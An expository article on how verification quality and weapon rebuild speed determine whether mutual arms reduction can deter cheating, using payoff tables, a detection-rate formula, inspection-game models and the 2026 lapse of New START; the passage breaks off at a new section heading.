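# How Verification Quality and Rebuild Speed Decide Whether Mutual Arms Reduction Is Feasible

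## What a mutual arms reduction has to guard against

A mutual arms reduction is an agreement between rival states in which each gives up weapons on condition that the other does too. It is one form of arms control, which *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), by the economist Thomas Schelling and the political scientist Morton Halperin, defines as any military cooperation between potential enemies that makes war less likely, limits its scope and violence if it comes, or lowers the political and economic cost of preparing for it. That definition also covers hotlines between capitals and advance notice of missile tests. Reductions are riskier than these measures. A state loses little if its rival never answers the hotline, but if it destroys its missiles while its rival hides some, it is worse off than before it signed.

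Much of the practical experience with arms reduction comes from nuclear weapons. More recently, researchers have asked whether rivals could hold each other to limits on the chips and data centres used to train AI systems, where hidden or revived capability is also a concern.

### Why both sides can want fewer weapons and still cheat

Suppose two states have agreed to reduce their arms, and each chooses between complying and breaking out. Breakout means a secret or sudden move out of the agreement to gain an advantage before the other side can respond. A state's payoff is C when both comply, T when it breaks out and the rival does not respond, R when the arms race resumes, and S when it complies while its rival breaks out. Each cell in the table below lists the state's own payoff first and the rival's second, using numbers invented for illustration.

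| | Rival complies | Rival breaks out |
|---|---|---|
| State complies | C, C (3, 3) | S, T (0, 5) |
| State breaks out | T, S (5, 0) | R, R (1, 1) |

The ordering T > C > R > S makes this a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players' individually sensible choices leave both worse off. Breaking out yields 5 instead of 3 if the rival complies, and 1 instead of 0 if the rival also breaks out. Both states therefore race, and each gets 1, although each would get 3 if both complied.

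Arms reduction can fail from fear as well as greed. Suppose a government sees no use in a weapons monopoly, so its T is 2 (again an illustration) and it prefers mutual compliance. If it puts the chance of a rival breakout at p, complying is worth 3(1 − p) to it and breaking out is worth 2(1 − p) + p. Complying is better only if p is below one half. So even a peaceful government will race if it is unsure enough of its rival, and the rival will take this as proof of bad intent.

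An agreement has a chance because real agreements run for years and each side can react, whereas the table describes a single simultaneous choice. A cheater receives T only until the other state notices and rebuilds. Both are then back in the race, and the payoff falls to R. In *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament*, a paper for a Stimson Center project on eliminating weapons of mass destruction, Fetter (1998) concluded that states have little incentive to defect if they expect any advantage from cheating to be short-lived. He also listed safeguards that would make cheating less rewarding or more dangerous, including defences against nuclear delivery, pledges to aid the victim of an attack, and international forces strong enough to punish the attacker.

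### Hiding, building and walking out

A state that wants to cheat on a reduction can keep weapons it has declared destroyed, build new ones in secret, or openly leave the agreement and race to rearm. All three leave it with weapons it promised not to have, but each requires something very different of the other side.

Retention is the hardest violation to detect. Several nuclear warheads would fit in an ordinary garage, as Fetter pointed out, and states assemble, move, store and dismantle them under cover. In 1992 the CIA estimated the Russian stockpile at 30,000 warheads, plus or minus 5,000. Russia's minister of atomic energy later said that the stockpile had peaked at 45,000, which cast doubt even on that wide range. Christopher Ford, a former US official for nonproliferation and treaty compliance, noted in *Why Not Nuclear Disarmament?* (2010) that detectors of the time could find shielded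 nuclear material only from within feet or inches. He added that the nuclear powers themselves may not know exactly how much plutonium and enriched uranium they have produced. If the records of a state that has complied do not balance, inspectors may raise a false alarm by accusing it of hiding material that never existed.

Fetter's remedy was for states to exchange full declarations of their warheads early, while they still had tens of thousands. Each would check the other's records for consistency and compare them with its own archived intelligence. Since neither government would know everything the other's satellites had photographed, both would have a reason to tell the truth. By the time stocks fell into the hundreds, the states would have been checking the declarations for years.

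Building weapons in secret leaves more evidence to find, because it takes time and requires materials, sites and people. The usual choke point is fissile material, the plutonium or highly enriched uranium that sustains the explosion. Ford warned that this choke point becomes less effective as more countries acquire plants to enrich uranium or to separate plutonium from spent reactor fuel. Inspectors would then have to look for other kinds of weapons work, much of which gives off no radiation and some of which has innocent uses.

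In an open breakout, a country with reactors and nuclear material rejects inspections and starts building a weapon in full view. Ford judges that no technology can rule this out. Stopping it depends on political enforcement and on whether others can respond before the country has a weapon.

### The response window

Comparing these routes requires a few measures of time. Rebuild time runs from the start of a secret rebuild until the cheater has the forbidden capability. The decisive lead is how long the cheater must then stay ahead for its advantage to be worth having. Response delay is the time the complying state needs after detection to restore the balance, including any rebuilding of its own. The response window is the rebuild time plus the decisive lead, minus the response delay. It starts when the violation starts, and detection within it is early enough to deny the cheater its gain.

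Suppose, for illustration, that rebuilding takes 12 months, the cheater needs a 6-month lead, and the victim needs 8 months to respond. The cheater must stay ahead until month 18, so the victim must start responding by month 10, which makes the window 10 months. If the cheater kept hidden weapons all along, the rebuild time is zero and the window is 0 + 6 − 8 = −2 months, so even finding the weapons on the first day would be too late. In an open breakout, the victim knows at once and restores the balance in month 8, four months before the cheater finishes rebuilding. But if the victim needed 20 months to respond, the same breakout would succeed even though the victim knew about it from the start.

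So retention is almost entirely a problem of detection, and open breakout is almost entirely a problem of speed. Secret building depends on both, and a slow rebuild can help make up for mediocre inspectors by giving them more months to discover the work.

Slower rebuilding helps disarmed states only to the extent that it delays a cheater more than the state that must respond. In the window formula, it lengthens both the time a cheater needs and the response delay of a victim that has to rebuild, so a year added to both cancels out. This explains why two camps that both worry about breakout can disagree about how fast rebuilding should be. Theodore Taylor, whose 1995 proposal Fetter cited, wanted to ban civilian as well as military nuclear activity, which would put every state as far as possible from a weapon. Jonathan Schell and Michael Mazarr argued that disarmed states should keep the capacity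 to reassemble weapons within weeks, so that a would-be cheater expects a prompt response.

### What makes verification effective

Verification means establishing whether the parties to an agreement are keeping it, through satellites, data exchanges or inspectors on the ground. Its quality depends on how reliably and how soon it reveals a violation, and on how rarely it leads to accusations against states that have complied. The detection rate, the chance per month that an ongoing violation is discovered, measures reliability and speed together. In *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, Wan, Tefera and colleagues sorted 128 arms control treaties concluded between 1817 and 2021 by their degree of oversight, and nearly 40 percent had none of any kind. Of the rest, some give an independent body the right to check compliance, while others rely on states' reports about themselves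 or provide only for consultation when a party raises a concern.

No verification system finds everything, so the practical question is how much is enough. The usual answer comes from Paul Nitze, an American negotiator in the 1980s talks with the Soviet Union on intermediate-range missiles. He called verification effective if the United States could detect any militarily significant breach "in time to respond effectively", and so deny the other side the benefit of it. James Baker, as secretary of state, later added during the negotiations on strategic weapons that verification should also detect patterns of marginal violations that pose no immediate risk, presumably because small breaches can add up or show that a party is testing what it can get away with. Ford, who quoted both men, thought the Nitze-Baker standard was as close to an official test as anyone had offered.

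Under Nitze's test, inspectors must detect cheating before the response window closes. With the 10-month window above, inspectors who are certain to uncover any cheating but take two years to do it fail, while less reliable inspectors with a good chance of finding it by month 10 come much closer to passing. Whether an agreement is verifiable therefore depends on how fast the weapons could be rebuilt and how fast the victim could respond, as well as on its inspection clauses.

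The standard also depends on the phrase "militarily significant", meaning a violation large enough to change the strategic balance. In Ford's example, a Russia that secretly deployed 1,566 warheads under a limit of 1,550 would exceed it by one percent and barely affect the balance, but 16 warheads would matter enormously if no other country had any. The threshold also varies with the potential victim. The United States might tolerate some doubt about a few hidden warheads, while a country as small as Israel could not. Missile defences raise the threshold, in Ford's view, because they reduce the value of a handful of weapons.

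Fetter used nearly the same test but declined to put numbers on it. He wrote that nobody can say in advance whether one weapon or a hundred would be significant, or whether a day or a year would be timely warning. He and Ford disagree about complete disarmament. Ford held that the margin of error at zero weapons must be close to zero, unless defences or a quick rebuild by the other powers could counter a cheater's first few weapons. Fetter thought verification could reduce the remaining doubt to a level that states might tolerate, but only in a more open and trusting world than the one he was writing in. That is a large condition, since distrust is what makes verification necessary. Both accept that some cheating could escape detection, and their disagreement is mostly a political one about how much a cheater would gain by it.

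### US-Russian limits in late 2026

As of late November 2026, no treaty limits the two largest nuclear arsenals. The last one, New START, capped the United States and Russia at 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each, on no more than 700 deployed missiles and bombers. It backed the caps with data exchanges, notifications and 18 on-site inspections a year. According to the Quincy Institute's *Strategic Prudence and Extending New START*, Russia stopped taking part in verification in February 2023 and the United States followed that June, though both said they would keep to the limits. Each country can still count the other's launchers by satellite, but deployed warheads are much harder to count without inspectors. The US State Department later reported that Russia may have slightly exceeded the warhead limit during parts of 2024.

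New START expired on 5 February 2026. Vladimir Putin had offered to observe its central limits for another year, but Washington never formally replied. Liang (2026) reported in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* that Donald Trump wanted a new treaty instead, and that Russia would respect the old limits only as long as the United States did. The press reported a six-month informal understanding, but no firm agreement followed. In mid-February, the senior US official Christopher Yeaw said, "I know of no such agreement" (quoted in Arms Control Association, *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor*, 2026).

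No successor has appeared since. Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) noted that they set no timetable and announced no arms control talks. Interfax's *Рябков не видит оснований для скорого возобновления диалога о ядерных вооружениях* reported that a day later the Russian deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, saw no grounds to expect formal negotiations soon, either with Washington alone or among the three countries. One idea is a voluntary three-way cap of 700 deployed missiles and bombers, which China could accept without giving anything up. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility* judged that it could become unstable without formal verification.

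Some reductions could also be reversed quickly. New START limited deployed warheads but not stored ones, and the day after it lapsed a US under-secretary of state said his country retained non-deployed capacity it could use if the president ordered it. Rose Gottemoeller, who led the American negotiators on New START, warned the Senate that Russia could load extra warheads onto existing missiles faster than the United States could. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *The United States and Russia Can’t Give Up on Arms Control Now*, some increases on either side would take weeks or months and others years.

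## How detection rate and rebuild time jointly decide whether cheating pays

Rebuilding weapons in secret is a gamble for a government. If inspectors discover the work before the response window closes, the rival rearms in time and the arms race resumes. Otherwise, the government gets its breakout. The odds depend on the detection rate and the length of the window, and how much of each an agreement needs can be calculated with a short formula. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) applies this formula to a pause in AI development, but it works just as well for missiles or warheads.

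### The condition for compliance

Let m be the detection rate per month and w the response window in months. If we divide each month into n short intervals, a violation goes undetected in any one interval with probability 1 − m/n. It goes undetected in all nw intervals of the window with probability (1 − m/n)^(nw), which approaches exp(−mw) as the intervals get shorter. The inspectors therefore detect it in time with probability 1 − exp(−mw).

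The cheater gets R if they find the violation in time and T if they do not. Its expected payoff is

R × [1 − exp(−mw)] + T × exp(−mw) = R + (T − R) × exp(−mw).

Complying pays C, provided the rival complies too. So complying is at least as good as cheating when C − R ≥ (T − R) × exp(−mw). Rearranging and taking logarithms gives

m × w ≥ ln[(T − R) / (C − R)].

The right-hand side measures the temptation to cheat. It is larger when an unanswered breakout is worth more, and when mutual compliance is only slightly better than an arms race, because a cheater then has little to lose. S does not appear because a cheater facing a compliant rival never receives it.

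Only the product of m and w matters, so a higher detection rate can make up for a shorter window, and vice versa. If the window halves, the detection rate must double to deter the same cheater. Treaty provisions can affect any part of the formula. The Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* (2011) describes a verifiable treaty as a web of constraints that make cheating more complicated, more expensive or quicker to detect. Complications lengthen the rebuild time, expense lowers T, and quicker detection means a higher m.

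The formula assumes that every finding is true, though real inspectors sometimes raise false alarms, and that the detection rate is constant. In practice, a secret programme may be almost invisible while it consists of drawings and much easier to find once it has buildings and a workforce. If the rate varies, the sum of the monthly rates over the window replaces mw. Suppose, for illustration, that the rate is 0.01 a month in the first year and 0.10 a month afterwards. The sum is then 1.02 for a 21-month window but only 0.09 for a nine-month window, because the shorter window gives inspectors fewer months and includes only the months when the programme is hardest to detect.

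### A slow rebuild and a fast one

With invented payoffs of C = 3, T = 5, R = 1 and S = 0, the temptation is ln(4/2), or about 0.69, so inspectors need a 50 percent chance of finding a violation in time. A direct check gives the same answer, since an equal chance of 5 or 1 has an expected payoff of 3, the same as compliance.

Suppose also that the victim needs three months to respond and that the cheater wins its advantage as soon as it has the weapons, so the decisive lead is zero. The window is then the rebuild time minus three months.

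| Rebuild time | Response window | Detection rate needed per month | Average time to detection at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 21 months | 0.033 | 30 months |
| 12 months | 9 months | 0.077 | 13 months |
| 6 months | 3 months | 0.23 | 4.3 months |
| 4 months | 1 month | 0.69 | 1.4 months |
| 3 months or less | none | no rate is enough | – |

With a 24-month rebuild, fairly weak inspectors can deter cheating. On average they would take longer than the window to find the violation, but they have an even chance of finding it in time, which is enough with these payoffs. With a six-month rebuild, they need a detection rate seven times as high, although rebuilding is only four times as fast. The required rate rises more than the rebuild speed because the three-month response delay takes up an eighth of the longer rebuild and half of the shorter one.

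For the same reason, a quicker response helps most when weapons can be rebuilt quickly. If the victim could respond in one month instead of three, the required detection rate would fall from 0.23 to 0.14 for a six-month rebuild, but only from 0.033 to 0.030 for a 24-month one.

The required rate also depends on the payoffs. If an unanswered breakout were worth 9 instead of 5, the required chance of detection would rise from 50 to 75 percent, and every rate in the table would double.

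### Whose rebuild speed matters

The table holds the victim's response delay fixed, as if the victim had weapons in reserve. If the victim also has to rebuild, the window still shortens when the cheater is fast, but it lengthens if the victim can rebuild quickly.

The next table keeps the same payoffs, but the victim now needs one month to decide what to do and then has to rebuild. The cheater needs a decisive lead of six months. These numbers are again illustrative.

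| Cheater's rebuild time | Victim's rebuild time | Response window | Detection rate needed per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 24 months | 5 months | 0.14 |
| 6 months | 6 months | 5 months | 0.14 |
| 12 months | 6 months | 11 months | 0.063 |
| 6 months | 12 months | −1 month | no rate is enough |

When both sides rebuild at the same speed, that speed doesn't affect the cheater's lead, as the first two rows show. The lead is then the time before detection plus the month the victim spends deciding. The window for detection is therefore the decisive lead minus the decision time. If a lead of a few weeks were enough to win, a victim that took a month to decide would always be too late, however good the inspectors were.

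If the quick rebuild capacity that Schell and Mazarr favoured makes disarmed states safer, it must therefore do so through something other than the window. It could do so by lowering T, because rebuild speed also affects how much a successful breakout is worth. Even a completely successful cheater keeps its monopoly only until others rearm, which could take weeks or years. If T in the first table were 4 when rebuilding takes six months and 7 when it takes 24 months, the required rates would be 0.14 and 0.052. The slow rebuild would still be easier to police, but its advantage would shrink from a factor of seven to less than three.

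The payoff from a renewed race, R, can also change. Two states that can rearm quickly may rush, make mistakes and be tempted to strike first, which would lower R. A lower R makes getting caught worse: with R = 0 in the original example, the temptation falls from 0.69 to 0.51. When rebuilding is slow, the two states may remain almost disarmed for a long time after a violation is discovered. That could raise R to 2, where the temptation is 1.10. So slow rebuilding gives inspectors more time but may also make the punishment milder and the prize bigger. Which effect is stronger depends on the weapon, and the formula does not give a general answer.

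Disputes about whether a treaty is verifiable are often disputes about T. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, made a similar point about the American debate. In the 1960s and 1970s, those who called verification "adequate" generally believed that small changes in the balance between large arsenals did not matter. Those who later demanded "effective" verification thought even a marginal advantage was worth having. Two officials could agree about what satellites can detect and still disagree about the treaty because only one of them thinks the extra weapons would be useful.

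### Responding to a violation and paying to find it

Ikle (1960) argued in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* that a potential violator will ignore the risk of detection unless it expects the consequences to outweigh its gains. He considered the reaction of world opinion, the political reaction of the injured country, military measures to restore the situation that would have existed without the agreement, and measures that go further. A year later he wrote that "detecting violations is not enough", in an article that The Foreign Service Journal (2009) quoted approvingly.

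The compliance formula assumes that the response to cheating is restoration, so a cheater that inspectors catch in time receives R, as if there had been no agreement. A harsher response would lower this payoff. If a caught cheater received −1 instead of 1, the chance of detection needed to deter cheating would fall from 50 to 33 percent. A weaker response that left it with 2 would raise the figure to 67 percent. If it still received more than 3, it would do better by cheating than by complying, even if it were certain to be caught.

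Economic sanctions may not be enough to prevent this. According to Roberts (2001), Ikle saw a role for them but expected them to work better on cautious violators than on adventurous ones, and to be hard to sustain. A determined cheater might reasonably wait them out.

The threat to rearm is credible only if R is greater than S, meaning that the victim would rather return to the race than stay disarmed while its rival pulls ahead. Rearming recovers some of the victim's strategic position, but it costs money and may make war more likely. In the example R is 1 and S is 0, so the victim rearms. If the race were so dangerous that R fell to −1, the victim would do better to accept its inferior position. The threat would then not be credible, and a rival that knew this could cheat with little fear of inspectors. The dangers of an arms race therefore discourage cheating only until they also discourage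 the victim from rearming.

Both states must also be willing to pay for the monitoring, so it must cost each of them less than C − R, the most that either gains from the agreement. In the example, that limit is 2. Suppose, again as an illustration, that each 0.01 of monthly detection rate costs each state 0.1. Deterring cheating then costs each state 0.33 if rebuilding takes 24 months, which leaves most of the gain. If rebuilding takes six months, it costs 2.3, and both states would be better off in the arms race. They would refuse to sign even though enough monitoring could deter cheating.

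At this price, the highest detection rate the states could afford is 0.2 a month. That rate deters cheating only if the window is at least 3.5 months. With a three-month response delay, rebuilding must therefore take at least 6.5 months. Cheaper monitoring lowers this minimum rebuild time. A more valuable peace also lowers it, because it reduces the temptation to cheat and raises what the states will pay for monitoring.

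### Deterring a cheater or making sure it fails

An agreement that only just meets the compliance condition gives the victim of cheating little protection. In the example, a state that cheated anyway would succeed half the time. Detection deters cheating because the state would lose the benefits of compliance the other half of the time, but a state that complied would still end up with S if the other side's cheating succeeded.

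A government may want to hold the chance of a successful breakout below some level, whatever the rival's motives. Keeping it to 5 percent requires mw to be at least ln(20), or 3.0. The detection rate would then have to rise from 0.033 to 0.14 a month for the 24-month rebuild, and from 0.23 to 1.0 a month for the six-month rebuild. At a rate of 1.0, inspectors would take an average of one month to find a violation. Nitze's test is closer to this higher standard, because it concerns whether a breach would fail, not whether the other side would find the gamble attractive.

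Another advantage of the higher standard is that it depends less on guessing the rival's payoffs. A 50 percent chance of detection, set to deter a government with T = 5, will not deter one with T = 9, because cheating would then be worth 5 on average (halfway between 9 and 1) and complying only 3. With a 95 percent chance of detection, cheating would be the better choice only if T exceeded 41.

Better detection also makes an agreement more robust to mistrust. The compliance condition assumes that the rival complies. Even when the condition holds, mutual cheating remains a stable outcome, because a state that expects its rival to cheat has no reason to comply. If the chance of detection is exactly 50 percent, complying and cheating are equally good against a rival that complies, but cheating is better against one that cheats, so even a slight suspicion makes cheating the better choice.

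If the detection chance rises to 75 percent, cheating on a compliant rival is worth 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 5 = 2, while complying against a cheater is worth 0.75, since the victim notices in time three times out of four. If p is the chance that the rival cheats, complying is better when 3(1 − p) + 0.75p is greater than 2(1 − p) + p, which holds for any p below 80 percent. Without monitoring, cheating was the better choice at every level of trust. Verification beyond the bare minimum therefore lets two states comply even when each has serious doubts about the other, which minimal verification cannot do.

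### Why repeated dealings may not be enough

One could reply that states do not need all this, because they deal with each other year after year. If one cheats, the other can refuse to cooperate from then on, and losing that cooperation may be punishment enough.

This is right for some games. Suppose a cheater gets T in the first period and R in every later period, and let δ be its patience, the weight it gives to everything after the first period. Cheating is then worth (1 − δ)T + δR, and complying is at least as good when δ ≥ (T − C)/(T − R). With the payoffs above, the threshold is one half. The required chance of detection had the same formula. A state that cares enough about the future would comply even if every breakout succeeded for one period.

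This argument assumes that the victim will survive to punish the cheater. *Arming and Arms Races* (Fearon 2011) drops that assumption. In its model, each of two states decides in each period whether to add another unit to its stock of arms, sees what the other has done, and then decides whether to attack. In the simplest version, an attacker wins if it has at least a certain multiple of the defender's arms, and the winner takes over the loser permanently.

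If conquest is attractive enough relative to the cost of weapons, and the states are patient enough, two equal states build until neither could attack and win after one more round of building that the other didn't match. When an attacker needs a three-to-one advantage, they stop at one unit each, because a second unit would give only two to one. If two to one is enough, they stop at two units each, and if 1.5 to one is enough, they stop at three. As the required advantage approaches one to one, the stopping point rises without limit.

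Threats of future retaliation cannot hold arms below this level, because a state that disarmed further and then discovered a breakout could lose the war before retaliating. In Fearon's model, lower arsenals become safe only if one of the conditions that set the level changes, such as the advantage an attacker needs or the amount a state can build unseen. He suggested that arms control might work mainly by reducing that amount through better monitoring.

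How far states can safely reduce their arsenals depends on detection and rebuild time. Suppose a state can build 10 missiles a month and its rival needs three months to notice and react, so the state can add 30 missiles unanswered. If an attacker needs a 1.5-to-one advantage, each side must keep more than 60 missiles to be safe, since 60 + 30 is exactly 1.5 times 60. If the rival could react after one month, each side would need more than 20. If the reaction still took three months but building speed were halved, each would need more than 30. In this illustrative extension of Fearon's rule, weak verification may still permit some reduction, but it raises the level at which reductions have to stop.

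Negotiation has another use in the model if weapons are costly to maintain. Suppose a new defensive technology lowers the stable level from four units each to three. Neither state dares to scrap a unit alone, because having three units against four would invite an attack, but both can safely scrap one at the same time.

Unequal building speeds are more dangerous than equal ones. In a part of the draft that Fearon called preliminary, a state that can build much faster than its rival attacks at the outset. If its advantage is smaller, both states build for a while, and then each has to guess whether the other will continue. War can follow if the faster builder continues and the slower one stops.

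In their working paper *The Elusive Quest for Disarmed Peace* (2023, revised 2025), Caro-Burnett, Galiani and Torrens examine how much it matters whether a defeat is permanent. In each period of their model, two states choose how much to arm, observe each other's choice, and then either divide a resource peacefully or fight over it. Neither state can hide its arms, so the model isolates the effect of repeated dealings.

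If neither state can eliminate the other, enough patience can sustain disarmament, as the optimistic argument predicts. Suppose war destroys none of the resource. Two disarmed states each get half of it each period. A state that arms slightly while its rival has no arms takes everything for one period, after which both arm and fight, and each expects a quarter. Disarmed peace can last if patience is above (1 − ½)/(1 − ¼), or two thirds.

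The result reverses if the winner of a war sometimes has an opportunity to eliminate the loser for good. As states become extremely patient, permanent peace becomes impossible. They may cooperate for a time, but they fight as soon as the opportunity arrives. Eliminating a rival brings large losses now but benefits the winner forever and leaves nobody to punish it, so the states that care most about the future find it most attractive.

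Caro-Burnett and colleagues find that very patient states can sustain disarmed peace if the loser can eventually recover and contest the resource again. The winner then gains only a temporary advantage, followed by long punishment. Less patient states may still fight if eliminating a rival takes few resources and war does little damage. A victim's ability to rebuild therefore helps sustain peace even when rebuilding is too slow to stop a breakout, because it keeps the breakout from settling the rivalry permanently.

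Both models assume unusually extreme stakes. In practice, a state that secretly kept a few warheads might coerce its rival for a while, but it could rarely conquer or eliminate it. Fearon's later published model, in *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy* (2018), is also less severe. States can agree to limit their arms, but a "war constraint" prevents them from going so low that attack becomes attractive.

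If the victim would survive a breakout, the threat of future punishment lowers the detection rate needed to deter cheating. Suppose that, with the original payoffs, a successful cheater gets its 5 for only one period before the race resumes. If it gives the future a weight of one quarter, a successful breakout is worth 0.75 × 5 + 0.25 × 1 = 4, and the detection rate needed for the six-month rebuild falls from 0.23 to 0.14 a month. With a weight of one half, the breakout is worth no more than compliance, so cheating is deterred even without monitoring. But if the breakout would be permanent, future punishment adds no deterrence, and inspectors have to find the violation while the victim can still respond.

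## Inspection games: scarce inspections, missed violations and false alarms

The compliance condition in the previous section takes the detection rate as given. In practice, inspectors can inspect only occasionally, and a state that intends to cheat will choose when to do so. An inspection game models this contest mathematically. Probably the first in the open literature appeared in Dresher's (1962) *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements*, from the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. In this game, the inspector has a fixed number of inspections and might use them on items from an assembly line, under a limit on military production, or on seismic events, under a ban on nuclear tests.

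### One inspection and two chances to cheat

Suppose an agreement lasts two periods and allows one inspection. The state can commit at most one violation, and it sees whether the inspector comes. An inspection in the same period as the violation always detects it. The inspector gets +1 for catching a violation, −1 for missing one and 0 if the state complies throughout. The state gets the negative of the inspector's payoff.

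The second period is easy to work out. If the inspector has already used the visit and the state has not yet cheated, the state can now do so safely, and the inspector gets −1. If the inspector has saved the visit, the state knows that it is coming and complies, so the inspector gets 0. The inspector's payoffs in the first period are therefore:

| | State complies in period 1 | State cheats in period 1 |
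|---|---|---|
| Inspector visits in period 1 | −1 | +1 |
| Inspector waits | 0 | −1 |

A predictable inspector always loses. If the state knows that the visit will come in period 1, it cheats in period 2, and if it knows that the inspector will wait, it cheats at once. So the inspector should visit in period 1 with some probability p. This yields −p if the state complies at first, and p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 if it cheats at once. The inspector can guarantee itself the most by making the two equal:

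−p = 2p − 1, so p = 1/3, and the value of the game to the inspector is −1/3.

The state can prevent the inspector from getting more than this value by cheating in period 1 with probability 1/3. When both play this way, the state cheats without being caught with probability 4/9, is caught cheating with probability 1/9, and complies in both periods with probability 4/9.

Longer agreements can be solved by the same method. With n periods and k inspections left, the first period is again a two-by-two game. If the state cheats, the inspector gets +1 or −1 as before. If it complies, they go on to a game with n − 1 periods and either k − 1 or k inspections. Dresher's solution for the value is

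v(n, k) = −(n − 1 choose k) / [(n choose 0) + (n choose 1) + … + (n choose k)],

where "n choose k" is the number of ways to pick k things out of n. For two periods and one inspection this is −1/(1 + 2), or −1/3. The next table applies the formula to an agreement of 12 monthly periods.

| Inspections in 12 months | Value to the inspector | Chance of a visit in the first month |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.85 | 8% |
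| 3 | −0.55 | 22% |
| 6 | −0.18 | 41% |
| 9 | −0.01 | 49% |

The game's value to the inspector stays below zero until there is an inspection for every month, because the state can always hope that the inspections will run out first. Heavier penalties do not change this. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) gives a more general formula, in which the two-period game is worth −1/(2 + b) to the inspector if the state loses b times its potential gain when caught. Even a penalty ten times the gain leaves the state an expected profit of 1/12 of that gain.

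### Why visible quotas are weak

The state profits here because it can count the visits. Avenhaus and Krieger (2020), in *Inspection Games over Time*, compared this game with one in which the state has to fix its plan before any visits take place. With two periods, the inspector can toss a coin to decide which one to inspect. A cheater has an even chance of success, and its expected gain falls from 1/3 to zero. More generally, when the gain from success equals the loss from getting caught, a state that has to plan in advance has no reason to cheat if inspections cover at least half the periods.

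With payoffs of 3 for compliance, 5 for breakout and 1 for a race, a cheater stands to gain 2 if undetected and lose 2 if caught. These equal stakes correspond to the 50 percent chance of detection from the previous section. Six inspections a year would be enough if the state could not observe them, but if it can, it still has an expected gain of 0.18 on Dresher's scale.

Inspectors can hardly hide their visits to a missile base. But von Stengel suggests that a treaty could set an overall frequency of inspection instead of a fixed number of visits, and use a public randomising device to decide when they happen. If the device gave every period a 50% chance of a visit, whatever had happened before, a state would gain nothing by waiting. The drawback is that neither side would know in advance how many visits there would be.

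An inspector who skips a period may never learn whether the state cheated then. Von Stengel considers a state that can cheat several times, for instance by stealing small amounts of nuclear material until it has enough for a bomb. He finds that the inspector's best schedule does not depend on how many thefts have already succeeded. With three periods and one inspection, the inspector should visit in the first period with probability 1/4 whether the state plans one violation or two, although the inspector's expected loss rises from 1/2 to 3/4. This result holds only if the penalty for each violation is proportional to the gain from it.

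### Announcing the odds

In Dresher's game, catching a cheater is the inspector's best outcome. A real government would usually prefer that no violation had occurred, since a violation means the agreement has failed. The mathematician Michael Maschler built this preference into the game in the 1960s and found that the inspector then gains by announcing its strategy first.

Suppose that a caught violation is worth −1/2 to the inspector instead of +1, while the state's payoffs stay the same. If neither side can commit in advance, the state cheats in period 1 with probability 2/3, and the inspector's expected payoff is −2/3. If the inspector instead publicly commits to visiting in period 1 with a probability just above 1/3, the state does slightly better by complying in period 1. It then cheats only in period 2, and only if the visit has already taken place, which happens about a third of the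 time. This commitment halves the inspector's expected loss to 1/3 and leaves the state no worse off.

The inspector announces the odds of a visit but keeps the date secret. It must also stick to those odds, because once it expects the state to comply, it would rather save the visit for later. For this, von Stengel describes a roulette wheel or similar device whose odds the other side can check. In his extended version of Maschler's game, the state complies as long as any inspections remain.

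### Better technology, used less often

Inspections also cost money, and no outside authority makes a government pay for them. In *Arms Control Verification and Other Games Involving Imperfect Detection*, Wittman (1989) asked when an agreement is desirable under these conditions and what can sustain it without a third party to enforce it. One paradox he describes is that countries will use verification technology less often as it improves.

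An invented example shows how this can happen. One state decides whether to inspect while its rival decides whether to cheat. The payoffs are the usual ones, with 0 for a victim that fails to notice a breakout, and each inspection lowers the inspecting state's payoff by 0.1. An inspection has a 60 percent chance of finding a violation in time, so the state has to inspect 83 percent of the time to keep the overall chance of detection at 50 percent. If the technology improves until inspections never miss, the state needs to inspect only half the time.

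Better detection also makes cheating rarer. Catching a cheater in time raises the victim's payoff from 0 to 1, so an inspection is worth its cost only if it has at least a 10 percent chance of finding a violation. The rival cheats 17 percent of the time with the weaker technology and 10 percent with the perfect one, and the inspecting state's expected payoff rises from 2.5 to 2.7. Both payoffs are far better than the 1 it would get from a race, so the agreement is desirable even though it never stops cheating altogether. But if inspections found fewer than half of all violations, even constant inspection would not deter the rival, and the agreement would be worthless.

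Cheating persists in this example because a state that was sure its rival was complying would stop paying for inspections. If the state instead made Maschler's kind of commitment and bound itself to use the perfect technology slightly more than half the time, the rival would comply, and the state's payoff would be about 2.95. Verification can therefore be strong with few inspections, as long as the other side believes that more could come at any time.

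### Detecting a violation in time

After the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, the main practical problem shifted from test bans to accounting for nuclear material (Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues, 1996, *Inspection games in arms control*). Plutonium measurements are never exact, so the models had to include statistical error. *Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 1995) combined the two lines of work by treating inspection as a statistical test against a strategic opponent, and showed that Maschler's idea of leadership fits naturally into this framework.

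In some models, the inspector tries to minimise the delay between a violation and its discovery. In others, it wins if it finds the violation within a critical time and loses otherwise. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear programmes, bases its critical times on how long it takes to turn material into the metal parts of a bomb. According to Avenhaus and Krieger, these times range from seven days for plutonium metal to one year for low-enriched uranium.

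These times correspond to the rebuild time in the response window. They equal the whole window only if the cheater's decisive lead equals the victim's response delay. Still, they show how much inspection different materials require. Inspectors need to cover half the periods if each critical time counts as one period, the stakes are equal, and the state cannot observe the schedule. That means inspecting plutonium metal in 26 randomly chosen weeks a year and low-enriched uranium in one randomly chosen year out of two.

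Avenhaus and Krieger also consider inspections that can miss a violation. In the two-period game with equal stakes, a 20 percent chance of a miss raises the state's expected gain from 0.33 to 0.38. If the chance exceeds 50 percent, the state will cheat even when it knows the inspector is coming.

### Missing cheats and accusing the innocent

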